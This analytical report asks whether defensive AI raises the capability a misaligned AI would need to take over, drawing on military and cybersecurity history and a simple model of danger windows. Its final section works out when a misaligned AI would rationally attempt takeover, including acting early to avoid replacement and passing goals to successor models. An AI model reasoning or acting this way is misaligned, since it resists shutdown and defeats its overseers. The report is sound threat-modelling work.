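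The company is much more exposed to its own AI. Any system able to repair most of the flaws would surely have a capability above 20, so the pumps would be safe only if the AI had no wish to harm them. If staff install the repairs instead, some flaws stay open longer and the threshold for outsiders drops from 55 to 50, but the AI would also need a capability of 50 to get something harmful past the staff. Wide permissions are better if the company trusts the AI. If it has serious doubts, having staff install the repairs is better, because this raises the threshold for the AI by 30 points and lowers the threshold for outsiders by only 5.

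An AI that makes each company safer may still endanger a whole country if every company uses it. Suppose 1,000 operators each have a 20% chance per year of a serious break-in, and the same AI cuts this to 8% for all of them. The average number of break-ins falls from 200 a year to 80. A 1% chance per year that the AI turns against every operator at once would raise the average to about 90, still less than half of what it was. But independent break-ins would almost never hit all 1,000 operators in the same year, so the shared AI increases the risk of losing them all at once, which is the risk that matters most for a takeover.

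If four unrelated models each served 250 operators and each had the same independent 1% risk of turning in a given year, the chance that all four would turn that year would be one in 100 million. But the chance that at least one would turn would rise to almost 4%, and a quarter of the operators might be enough for an attacker. Forethought similarly notes that military coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

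## When defenders adopted the attackers' technology

Armies have often faced a new weapon before they could counter it. Some copied the weapon, some built a defence against it, and some lost before they could do either. Siege cannon, the machine gun, the bomber and automated searches for software flaws are useful comparisons because attackers gained from each before defenders had fully responded. The table splits the machine gun into two cases because in most colonial wars only one side had it.

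| Technology | Who had it first | Time until an effective answer | Did winning become harder? | What the delay cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siege cannon | Both sides had guns, but large states first had guns that broke walls | About 90 years | Yes, sieges became slow and expensive again | Fortified towns in France and Italy |
| Machine gun, colonial wars | Mostly the invaders | Often too long to matter | Rarely | Independence |
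| Machine gun, 1914–18 | Both sides | Over three years, for the attackers | Yes, until attackers changed their methods | Huge casualties |
| Bomber | Several powers | About five years from the first British radar test | Yes by day, much less at night | Over 40,000 British civilians |
| Automated flaw-finding | University researchers | About 26 years from the first study to a large public service | Yes, for the flaws it can find | Years of exposure to findable flaws |

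### Cannon and angled fortresses

Europeans had guns for about a century before they could reliably break a strong wall with them. *The Military Revolutions of the Hundred Years' War* (Rogers, 1993) traces the first European guns to the 1320s. For decades, besiegers mostly fired over the walls at houses and waited for the town to run out of food. Defenders had guns too, and in 1356 an English garrison at Breteuil used cannon to destroy a French assault tower. Around 1420 a German writer was still confident that a well-equipped castle with good gunners could hold out against anything an enemy tried.

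By then the guns were already improving. Between 1400 and 1430, gunsmiths lengthened the barrels of large guns from about 1 to 1.5 times the width of the ball to at least three times. Powder makers began forming gunpowder into grains, which some gunners thought made it three times as powerful, and cheaper iron and more experienced gunsmiths cut the price of cannon by about a third. The French port of Harfleur held out against the English for over three months in 1440, but surrendered to French guns after 17 days in 1449. A run of improvements, rather than any single invention, produced this abrupt change in results, as with the Astra models and AISI's hardest network.

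The new artillery favoured whoever could pay for it. By 1442 the French government was spending more than twice as much on artillery as on arrows, lances and other traditional equipment, and Rogers argues that smaller neighbours generally couldn't afford large siege trains. Charles VIII of France brought 18,000 men and forty siege guns when he invaded Italy in 1494, according to Rebus Community, a publisher of open textbooks. In little over a year, eight of northern Italy's chief strongholds had fallen, including several thought impregnable, according to the University of Oxford's *French invasion of Italy, 1494*.

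Cannon may not fully explain the attackers' success. *The Romagna campaign of 1494* notes that contemporaries and later historians have also blamed the poor state of Italian armies and the disunity of the Italian states. Better walls would not have led those states to help each other.

Defenders responded by building a new type of fortress, with low, thick walls and squat, pointed bastions from which they could fire along the face of the neighbouring wall. Pepper (2000), in *Sword and Spade*, calls siege artillery the driving force behind this design. Parker (2022), in *Is The Military Revolution Dead Yet?*, dates guns able to smash walls to the 1430s and fortresses able to withstand them to the 1520s.

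These fortresses made towns harder to take, but not impossible. Siena fell in 1555 through hunger and terror after cannon had failed, according to Welsh's *The cruel siege of Siena*. To take 's-Hertogenbosch in 1629, the besiegers needed 40 kilometres of siege works around the town and an army of 25,000, according to the University of Oregon's *Was there a Military Revolution in Sixteenth- and Seventeenth-Century Europe?* Few states could have afforded such sieges often.

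Wei Dai had argued, much as Barten and Martin do, that a single field favouring attackers could be enough for disaster. In his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin replied that fields that favour defence can compensate for fields that don't. Cannon defeated castles, he said, but it isn't clear that physical warfare as a whole favours attack more today than it did 1,000 years ago.

This is a reasonable reading of the history of conquest, because an invader who breached a wall still had to feed an army, hold the territory and deal with the defenders' allies. It doesn't fit the history of destruction well, since a state with nuclear missiles can now ruin a country it could never occupy. Buterin also expects that the transition could be rough even if the end state favours defence, and it was the transition that affected the Italians of 1494.

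### The machine gun and the way armies used it

Hiram Maxim demonstrated the first fully automatic machine gun in 1884. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army with Maxim guns killed about 11,000 opponents and lost fewer than 50 men. The army also had artillery, gunboats and modern rifles, so the machine gun explains only part of this result.

African states knew what modern weapons could do, but often couldn't get enough of them. In 1890 European governments agreed in Brussels to restrict the sale of modern firearms across much of the continent. Ethiopia was an exception. Emperor Menelik II had imported large numbers of rifles, some from Italy, and in 1896 an army of around 100,000, mostly with firearms, defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa. Access to the attackers' technology raised the force needed to conquer Ethiopia, but it didn't protect the country permanently. Italy invaded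 again in 1935 with aircraft and mustard gas, and won.

Machine guns had helped invaders in Africa, but by 1914 all the major European armies had them, and they mostly helped defenders in trenches. On 1 July 1916, the first day of the Battle of the Somme, the British army suffered over 57,000 casualties, including more than 19,000 dead, and gained very little ground. Omdurman, where only the invaders had the advantage of machine guns, was therefore a very poor guide to how an attack would fare against defenders who also had them.

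The attackers eventually found an answer, mainly by changing how they fought. In *Military Power* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Biddle argues that since about 1900, how armies use their forces has mattered more than their weapons or numbers. Modern firepower kills troops who stand in the open, so survival depends on cover, dispersion, small units that can act independently, and artillery fire that forces the enemy to take cover while those units move. Defenders need similar skills, along with positions in depth and reserves. Armies that master these methods lose much less to new weapons than armies that don't.

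One of Biddle's test cases is the German offensive of March 1918. The Germans had hardly any tanks and no great advantage in numbers, yet they advanced up to 40 miles in about two weeks, after years in which attacks had gained very little. Another is Operation Goodwood in July 1944, when a British attack with over a thousand tanks stalled against a deep German defence after about seven miles. If weapons had decided these battles, we would expect almost the opposite results.

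Parker cites a related comparison by the historians MacGregor Knox and Williamson Murray. A battalion commander from 1914 would have struggled to understand the battlefields of summer 1918, but one from 1918 could have grasped the ideas behind the fighting of 1940 or even 1991. Armies changed their methods more in four years of war than in the next seven decades, despite the arrival of jets, missiles and computers.

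Biddle's argument suggests that the same defensive AI could add a great deal to *D* in one organisation and almost nothing in another. The results from the simulated company and military networks fit this, since the quality of the network mattered more than which AI defended it. But using forces well is a skill, and a misaligned AI might have more of it than the people and AIs it faced. Biddle's cases all involved human commanders, so they can't show how well good methods would work against an opponent that is much better at devising them.

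### Bombers and radar

German aeroplanes bombed London in daylight in June 1917 and killed 162 people. Fifteen years later, the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through". This was a common and reasonable opinion, because fighters took a long time to climb and nobody could see a raid coming early enough to send them to the right place.

In February 1935 British researchers showed that a receiver on the ground could detect radio signals reflected by an aircraft. By the outbreak of war in 1939, a chain of about 20 radar stations covered the southern and eastern coasts. The stations would have achieved little without the rest of the air defence system. Observers tracked raids once they were inland, all the reports went by telephone to a central filter room that removed duplicates and errors, and controllers then directed fighters to the raiders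 by radio. Germany also had good radar, but in 1940 it had no comparable system for directing fighters with radar, which again fits Biddle's view.

The defence worked well by day. In the Battle of Britain, Germany lost nearly 1,900 aircraft, while RAF Fighter Command lost just over 1,000. The Luftwaffe then turned increasingly to night raids. The system was much weaker at night because fighters couldn't find their targets. Bombing killed over 40,000 British civilians between September 1940 and May 1941, and effective radar inside the fighters came into wider use only towards the end of that period.

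Even in daylight, most bombers got through, and the defence relied on wearing the attacker down. If defenders shoot down 5% of the bombers on every raid, an air force of 1,000 gets 950 through the first time, but without replacements it has about 360 left after 20 raids. That loss rate can defeat a campaign that needs many raids, but not one that needs a single raid. After 1945 one bomber could carry a nuclear weapon, so a loss rate that would have won the Battle of Britain no longer protected a city.

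A misaligned AI that had to win many separate contests would be in the position of the 1940 bomber force, because it would lose something in each attempt and the defenders would learn more. An AI that needed only one success would be closer to the nuclear bomber.

### Automated flaw-finding

The fourth case is the closest to AI. A *fuzzer* is a program that feeds huge numbers of random or distorted inputs to another program and records which ones make it crash, since a crash may reveal a security flaw. In the first well-known study, published in 1990, university researchers used random input to crash or hang at least a quarter of the standard Unix utilities they tried. When fuzzers later came into large-scale use, people worried that they would help attackers find flaws faster, and they did, according to Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini,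 Cheng and colleagues, 2026).

Defenders could have used the same tool, fuzzing, much sooner. Heartbleed, an encryption flaw, had been in the software for two years when it was discovered in 2014. In 2015 the journalist Hanno Böck showed that an ordinary fuzzer could find it in about six hours. In December 2016 Google launched OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously tests open-source software. It found over 1,000 bugs in its first five months, including about 265 possible security flaws (Vijayan, 2017, *Google Fuzzing Service for OS Finds 1K Bugs in Five Months*). Over eight years it helped maintainers fix more than 11,000 vulnerabilities (Infosecurity Magazine, *Google OSS-Fuzz Harnesses AI to Expose 26 Hidden Security Vulnerabilities*).

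Someone who attacks that software with a simple fuzzer today will therefore find far fewer bugs than they would have in 2010. This improvement required Google to pay for the computers and maintainers to connect their projects and fix the bugs.

DARPA, the US defence research agency, tried to take this further with a two-year contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws without human help. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), taking 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. Its earlier *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gave lower rates, 77% and 61%, because the organisers first counted 70 planted flaws. The teams also found 18 flaws that had not been planted. Each successful task cost about $152.

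The percentages combine the work of all seven teams, so they overstate what an organisation with one of these systems could expect. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes other conditions that helped. The organisers supplied ready-made entry points for testing the software, and each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. Most of the planted flaws were hand-made variations on historical ones. At the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found only 37% of the planted flaws. Better systems surely explain much of the rise, but the teams also had more freedom in how they ran their systems in the final.

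The new contest also had no attacker, whereas in DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, automated systems attacked each other's programs while defending their own. The new contest gave up to six points for a repair and at most two for proving that a flaw existed, and nobody tried to exploit the flaws that teams had missed. It is therefore good evidence about repair but little evidence about the balance between attackers and defenders.

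The 20 remaining flaws could matter a great deal, as in the ten-flaw example. If one product contained all 63 flaws and an attacker had an independent 10% chance of finding each, repairing 43 of them would lower the attacker's chance of finding at least one from almost 100% to 88%.

By March 2026 the finalists' systems had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 real projects, including Android and Linux, according to Cybersecurity Dive, though operators of critical infrastructure have been slow to adopt the systems.

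Carlini and colleagues expect language models to follow the path of fuzzers and "eventually" help defenders more than attackers. Until then, as some of their own findings show, software hardened against one generation of tools can still be vulnerable to the next. Mythos Preview found a non-critical weakness in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, that had been exploitable for 16 years. Every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed it, although FFmpeg is among the most thoroughly tested programs in the world.

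The advantage can also shift quickly. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that its model Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. In one test on Firefox flaws, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview, announced a month later, did so 181 times. A defence policy based on the Opus 4.6 result would have been out of date within about a month.

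### How far the cases carry over

Both sides in these cases were people with roughly the same range of intelligence. An Italian engineer could understand what a French cannon did to a wall and design a different wall. Defenders would be in a similar position if they faced an AI only slightly better than their own trusted systems. If the AI were far ahead of everyone, defenders might see that they were losing but not understand why.

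The weapons were also visible. A bombardment was obvious, and a crash found by a fuzzer leaves an input that anyone can rerun. Even so, experts often misjudged what they saw. The German writer of 1420 trusted castles just before they began to fall, while many generals in 1914 and politicians in 1932 overestimated attack. A misaligned AI could make such mistakes more likely by hiding what it can do until it acts.

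Time is a more serious difference. Copying a method was sometimes fast. The Swedish king Gustavus Adolphus won at Breitenfeld in September 1631 with volley fire, in which ranks of musketeers shoot together. Parker notes that his enemies used it against him 14 months later. Volley fire required drill, but the angled fortress required towns to rebuild their walls. Britain's radar defence took about five years from the first test to the Battle of Britain. If attackers' capabilities doubled every four months, as AISI has estimated for recent leading models, they would double 15 times in five years. Defensive AI would also improve, but it would speed up design more than construction and installation.

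None of these weapons could choose a side, although an enemy could capture a cannon or jam a radar. Hired soldiers are a closer parallel to AI because they could turn against their employers. In 1447 the citizens of Milan declared a republic and hired Francesco Sforza, one of the best commanders in Italy, to defend it against Venice. He made a deal with Venice the following year, besieged Milan and became its duke in 1450. Hiring him gave the Milanese the military capability they needed, but it also made them easier to conquer. The four technologies can help estimate how much defensive AI adds once people have reason to trust it, but they don't provide that reason.

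### The defenders who did not survive

People tend to remember the cases in which defenders adapted. Suppose ten states face a new weapon, and four adapt and survive while six fall. If historians write about all four survivors but only one of the states that fell, defenders will have survived in 80% of the recorded cases, although the true survival rate is 40%.

Constantinople, one of the losses that people remember, fell to the Ottomans in 1453 after a siege of less than two months. According to the Byzantine historian Doukas, a gun-maker named Orban had left the emperor's service for better pay from the Ottoman sultan. Fortresses that could have resisted such guns did not appear until some 70 years later, in Italy.

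A broader record looks worse for defenders than the four cases do. Parker quotes the economic historian David Fieldhouse's estimate that colonies and former colonies of European states covered 35% of the world's land in 1775 and 84.4% in 1914. Technology was not the only reason for this expansion. Devereaux (2021), in *Collections*, notes that the fortresses and firearms are central to a long dispute about whether Europe had a "military revolution". Ottoman and Chinese armies were also using or describing volley fire at about the same time as the Dutch. But the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that defenders usually catch up in time.

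Selection bias can also make attackers look too strong, because writers remember the weapons that brought down walls or empires more readily than the ones defenders soon contained. In April 1915, German chlorine gas opened a gap several miles wide in the Allied line at Ypres. Soldiers had improvised masks within days and much better ones within about a year, and gas did not win the war for either side. A representative sample would include many such weapons, but nobody has compiled one that could give a reliable success rate for defenders.

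The larger problem is that a successful AI takeover would leave no independent defenders to apply its lessons, and no historical record could include an earlier example. Europe adapted to cannon partly because, when towns in Normandy and Italy fell, engineers elsewhere learned what to build and had decades to build it. Software maintainers likewise learned from Heartbleed because the internet survived it. People could learn in the same way from failed or partial attempts by AIs, and have begun to do so from the break-in at Hugging Face.

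## What a moving threshold does to capability forecasts

People can keep learning from failed takeover attempts only until some AI is able to succeed, so it would help to know when that will be. Most forecasters instead estimate when AI will reach a certain level of capability, such as matching the best human researchers. Readers often treat that date as the date when takeover becomes possible, which is right only if the level equals the takeover threshold and the threshold doesn't move in the meantime.

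Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts that an AI will reach a capability of 50 in 2028, and that 50 was the threshold when the forecast came out. By 2028, defensive AI has raised the threshold to 65. If the AI gains 5 points a year and the threshold stays at 65, takeover becomes possible in 2031. If the threshold also rises by 5 points a year, takeover never becomes possible. If instead the threshold has fallen to 40 by 2028 because companies have handed so many of their control systems to AI, takeover may have become possible as early as 2026.

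### An illustration of the danger window

A danger window is a period in which some misaligned AI could be above the takeover threshold. The small model below, which uses invented numbers and is not a forecast, illustrates what determines whether a window opens.

Attack capability doubles every *T* months, so after *t* months it is

*A*(*t*) = 2^(*t*/*T*)

The defenders' AI follows the same path ℓ months later, where ℓ is the attacker's lead plus the diffusion lag. The defenders also start with more money, computers and soldiers, so the attacker has to be *g* times as capable as their AI to win. The threshold is never lower than θ0, the level against people without advanced AI:

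θ(*t*) = the larger of θ0 and *g* × 2^((*t* − ℓ)/*T*)

An attacker that has passed θ0 is therefore above the threshold if

2^(*t*/*T*) ≥ *g* × 2^((*t* − ℓ)/*T*)

Dividing both sides by 2^((*t* − ℓ)/*T*) leaves

2^(ℓ/*T*) ≥ *g*

The left side is the earlier formula for converting a lead in months into a ratio, now with the diffusion lag included. The inequality no longer depends on the date *t*, so if *g*, ℓ and *T* stay constant, it holds either in every month or in none. If it holds, a danger window opens as soon as the attacker passes θ0 and never closes, and a perfect forecast of when AI will pass θ0 gives the opening date. If it doesn't hold, the window never opens, and the same forecast doesn't help predict takeover.

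Suppose the attacker has a three-month lead and defences take another 12 months to install, so ℓ is 15. Let *g* be 10 and θ0 be 64.

| | Capability doubles every 6 months | Capability doubles every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of attacker to defenders' AI, 2^(ℓ/*T*) | 5.7 | 181 |
| Month in which the attacker reaches θ0 | 36 | 12 |
| Threshold in that month | 113 | 64 |
| Attack capability a year later | 256 | 4,096 |
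| Threshold a year later | 453 | 226 |

In the slower case, the attacker reaches θ0 after three years, but the defenders have already raised the threshold to 113, and the attacker never catches up. In the faster case, the defenders' AI is so far behind that it hasn't yet raised the threshold when the attacker reaches θ0. A year later, it has raised the threshold, but the attacker's capability is 18 times that level.

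With capability doubling every two months, the window closes once ℓ falls below about 6.6 months. Giving the defenders an AI as good as the attacker's would not close it, because that would remove only the three-month lead, and the remaining 12 months of diffusion lag would still leave the attacker ahead by a factor of 64. To close the window by increasing *g* instead, defenders would need more than 181 times the attacker's resources, whereas 10 times was enough at the slower pace.

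### How a window could open and later close

A window can be temporary only if *g*, ℓ or *T* changes. This is easiest to see by counting how many times capability has doubled in the past ℓ months. When *g* is 10, an attacker above θ0 needs about 3.3 doublings in that period.

Suppose capability has been doubling every six months, so there have been 2.5 doublings in the past 15 months. Progress then speeds up to one doubling every two months. About two and a half months later, the number of doublings in the past 15 months passes 3.3 and a window opens. A year after the speed-up, organisations start installing defences faster, which shortens ℓ by half a month every month. They need about 17 months to bring ℓ below 6.6 months, so the window stays open for a little over two years. If they had started when progress sped up, the window would have closed a year sooner.

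Slowing AI progress would also help, but not immediately. If progress returned to the old pace and ℓ stayed at 15 months, the window would close after about 12 and a half months. If progress stopped completely, it would close after a little over eight months, because defenders would keep installing what researchers had already invented. The delay that *AI 2040* recommends could work partly this way. It would have to apply to the attacker too, and the attacker could still strike before the window closed.

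Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) describe a similar problem with military equipment in *AI and International Security*. They imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times as fast. The United States plans to build 12 Columbia-class submarines, which carry nuclear missiles and depend on being hard to find. Before the last one deployed, detection science would already be 50 years past the level expected at the end of that submarine's service life. The navy would be building submarines no more slowly than before, but in each year of delay, detection research would advance as far as it used to in ten.

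Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, said in an interview that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs the technology. In the model's terms, he is more worried about the delay, ℓ, than about the quality of the AI. An extra month of delay multiplies the attacker's advantage by 1.12 if capability doubles every six months, and by 1.41 if it doubles every two months.

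### What the model leaves out

The all-or-nothing result assumes that the threshold rises in proportion to the capability of the defenders' AI, which is a version of the steeper of the two earlier rules, using ratios instead of points. If doubling that capability raised the threshold by only 41%, the attacker would gain on the threshold with every doubling. In the six-month case, where the attacker starts a factor of 1.8 below the threshold, it would catch up in about ten months. If each doubling multiplied the threshold by 2.8 instead, the threshold would rise faster than the attacker's capability. Even the attacker's 18-fold surplus in the two-month case would disappear after about 17 months, with *g*, ℓ and *T* all constant. How steeply the threshold rises with defensive capability is unmeasured, and it could matter more than any of the three quantities in the formula.

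The model also assumes that growth continues forever, but attackers may eventually run short of software flaws. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes the serious flaws disclosed in October 2026 as part of an exponential rise that will eventually level off, though he expects this to take a long time. If he is right, computer security could have a danger window that closes as the supply of flaws shrinks, but this would not close a similar window in biology.

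A single ℓ does not distinguish a bank that installs a defence in a month from a water company that needs three years. If the attacker can choose its target, the slowest organisation's ℓ may be the right one to use.

In this model, defensive AI can't lower the threshold below θ0, but in reality it might, because AI that runs power stations could be seized or turn out to be misaligned. The model also leaves out uncertainty. An attacker slightly below the threshold has no chance of winning in the model, whereas a real one might have a one-in-three chance and think it worth taking.

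### What current forecasts compare AI with

In November 2026, the *AI 2027* forecasters moved their forecast dates much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026). They all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly AI good enough that an AI company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

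Both milestones are defined relative to human skill, so neither depends on whether hospitals have fixed their networks or whether another company has a trustworthy AI of the same ability.

| Forecast or trend | Baseline | Does the baseline include defenders? |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI Researcher | The best human researchers, working without AI | No |
| AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Top human experts | No |
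| AISI's doubling times for cyber tasks | The time a human expert would need | No, nobody guards the targets |
| Toby Ord's date for AI capable of taking over the world | The world | Yes, if he means the world as it will be then |

The second milestone may be a fair guide to θ0. If Karnofsky is right that hundreds of millions of AIs of ordinary human ability could defeat people who had no AI of their own, then AIs better than every expert certainly could. But to forecast a takeover, one would also have to estimate whether those AIs would be misaligned, how far defenders had raised the threshold, and whether the AIs would try. Lifland and his colleagues address misalignment, and think companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher. The milestone could also come too late to serve as a warning, because an AI that was superhuman only at hacking or biology might find a route to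 takeover before it mastered everything else.

The first milestone is stronger evidence about *T* than about attack capability. A company with superhuman AI researchers could use them for attack, defence or neither, but its AI would improve faster in any case. Some of this speed-up has already happened. The forecasters' main new evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of this acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues convert into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI.

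Suppose the historical doubling time was six months and ℓ is again 15. At 1.3 times the old speed, the ratio of the attacker's AI to the defenders' is 9.5, so no window opens when *g* is 10. A window does open at twice the speed, where the ratio is 32, and at three times, where it is 181. METR's uncertainty about the current speed is therefore enough to change whether a window opens, even before adding any uncertainty about the future.

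The forecasters' record is a reason to expect further revisions. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median date for automating software engineering from late 2029 to mid-2028. Most of the methods in the November update point to 2027, though one gives mid-2028.

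In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the past 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had also expected too little. The leaders of AI companies had mostly been slightly too optimistic.

If forecasters underestimate the speed of progress, the attacker will pass θ0 sooner than expected, and the defenders will be further behind when it does. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* similarly argues that when AI speeds up AI research, people will reach each level of capability less prepared and with weaker means of control if this helps capabilities more than alignment or governance.

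Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, has made one of the few forecasts of when AI could take over the world. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Ord's median date for AI that could do this and at least double the pace of scientific progress is 2038. Ord can't rule out its arrival within nine months. If he means taking over the world as it will be in 2038, his forecast already includes a guess about defenders. If he means today's world, his forecast is much closer to a forecast of θ0. In that case, two people who agreed on 2038 could still disagree completely about the danger.

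### Doubling times for cyberattacks

AISI's measurements come closest to a direct estimate of *T* for one kind of attack. It estimates how long each of its hacking tasks would take a human expert, then finds the length of task that an AI completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than either trend predicted, and in May AISI could not tell whether they had started a faster trend. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks.

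The model's result is sensitive to which of these doubling times is used. With ℓ at 15 months, a doubling time of eight months gives a ratio of 3.7, 4.7 months gives 9.1, and 4.2 months gives 11.9. With *g* at 10, only the last opens a window. The dividing line is at about 4.5 months, and AISI's 4.7-month estimate is too uncertain to settle whether a window opens, because leaving out a single AI model could move it to anywhere between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The estimate's closeness to the dividing line is a coincidence, since 15 and 10 are invented numbers. But with realistic values for ℓ and *g*, the available data might well be just as indecisive.

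Task length is also a questionable measure of attack capability. An AI that can complete tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as hard to defend against. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It also limited how much computing the AI could use, which makes the AI look weaker than it is. AISI says its data can't show when AI will reach any particular threshold, or how it would fare against defended systems.

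The AI Futures forecasters had a similar difficulty with a simpler target, fully automated coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say it is unclear what task length corresponds to that target, or whether any finite length does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. If forecasters can't reliably infer from task length whether an AI can replace a programmer, it is even harder to infer whether it can beat a defended country.

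### Time to adapt

Forecasts can still be useful when the threshold moves, because defenders can use them to decide what to prepare for. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given AI capability that has spread to a given extent. In this report's notation, adaptation raises θ without anyone having to limit *A*.

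Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, argues that people should make the most of an "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's first appearance in leading models and its wide spread. She distinguishes policies that target the most advanced systems at any given time from policies that target a fixed capability, such as helping a novice make smallpox. The most advanced systems remain expensive and fairly easy to track, but a fixed capability soon becomes much cheaper to reproduce. Trying to keep it out of everyone's hands forever would require ever more intrusive surveillance and would still fail.

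The buffer gives defenders time to train the staff of power companies, stockpile protective equipment or prepare to make vaccines quickly. Many of these measures need no AI. In Toner's view, developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping a new capability out of general circulation for longer, and researchers can lengthen it by predicting the capability sooner, so that preparation starts before it arrives. She thought people could already foresee AI helping novices create known pathogens, so the buffer for that danger had begun.

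AISI put the gap between closed and open-weight models at 6–10 months for most of 2025 and 4–7 months for later models. This gap gives a rough idea of the buffer in cybersecurity. Suppose, for illustration, that defenders need 12 months to prepare for a new capability. The table shows how long they would be exposed, using the midpoint of each AISI range.

| Attacker | Buffer | Exposure without warning | Exposure if defenders start six months early |
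|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals with an open-weight model, 2025 | 8 months | 4 months | None |
| Criminals with an open-weight model, 2026 | 5.5 months | 6.5 months | About two weeks |
| The leading model itself, if misaligned | None | 12 months | 6 months |

The last row shows why Toner limits her argument to misuse by people. She is much less hopeful that adaptation would protect people from machines more capable than they are. A misaligned leading model could use a capability before it spreads. Early warning helps against both human attackers and such a model, but against the model it may be the only part of the buffer defenders have.

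Even against criminals, the buffer may be too short. Toner warns that if AI advances very quickly, people might have to deal with several new dangers at once. The heads of five allied countries' cybersecurity agencies seem to share this concern, warning that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years" (Computer Weekly, *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*, 2026).

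Short gaps also appear after developers have written a fix. Firefox's developers publish their security fixes before users receive the updated browser. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 used these fixes to build working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the user. This delay is a danger window on a very small scale. It closes when users install the update, and another can open when the developers publish their next fixes. Shipping updates sooner would shorten it without any improvement in defensive AI.

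### Whether an AI would wait for the threshold

The classic arguments for expecting an AI to attempt a takeover, from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky among others, rely heavily on takeover being easy. If an AI were almost certain to succeed and could do so in many different ways, even a mild preference for more resources might be enough to make it try. If success is uncertain, the AI also has to consider how bad failure would be and what it could get by cooperating.

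Let *S* be how much the AI values a successful takeover, *F* how much it values a failed one, and *B* the value of its best peaceful alternative. If it simply maximises expected value, it should act when its chance of success is greater than

(*B* − *F*)/(*S* − *F*)

With *S* at 100, the required chances are:

| What the AI expects if it cooperates | Failure is worth 0 | Failure is worth −100 |
|---|---|---|
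| A long and fairly good future (*B* = 60) | 60% | 80% |
| Replacement within months (*B* = 5) | 5% | About 53% |

Ord has pointed out that a model that expects to be replaced within months may have to act as soon as it has any chance of winning. Such a model has little to lose, so it might act on a one-in-20 chance of success if failure would be no worse for it than replacement. Raising the threshold would make an attempt less likely to succeed but might not prevent it. Developers could do more to discourage an attempt by giving the model a better peaceful alternative, such as a credible promise to store it and run it again later.

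An AI's best time to attempt a takeover also depends on whether the threshold is rising or falling. Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of success now and would have a 60% chance in a year, but has only a 25% chance of still being in use by then. Waiting gives it a 15% chance overall, so if it cares only about winning, it should act now. If it were sure to remain in use, it would do better to wait. An AI that sees defenders catching up has a reason to hurry even if nobody plans to replace it, because its chances will get worse. Defenders who are about to close a danger window should therefore expect the risk of an attempt to rise shortly before they finish.

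Fast progress has mixed effects on early takeover attempts. It encourages them by shortening the time before a newer model replaces the current one. But if the current model helps to design its successor, it might pass on its goals. The interview with Ord includes this possibility, in which one scheming model compromises a whole line of more capable ones. A model that expected its successor to want the same things would lose little by being replaced and could leave the takeover to it. Developers would then miss the warning that an early, clumsy attempt would have given them.

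A higher threshold can also make imperfect training more useful. An AI with a strong aversion to lying or breaking into data centres can avoid both if it has many other routes to takeover. If defenders have closed all but a few routes, and each of those requires lying or breaking in, the same aversion might be enough to stop it. An AI that cares only about results within the next year also has nothing to gain from a takeover that requires three years of building factories. Defenders could therefore remove impatient AIs' motive for takeover by closing the quick routes, though they would still have to worry about patient AIs.
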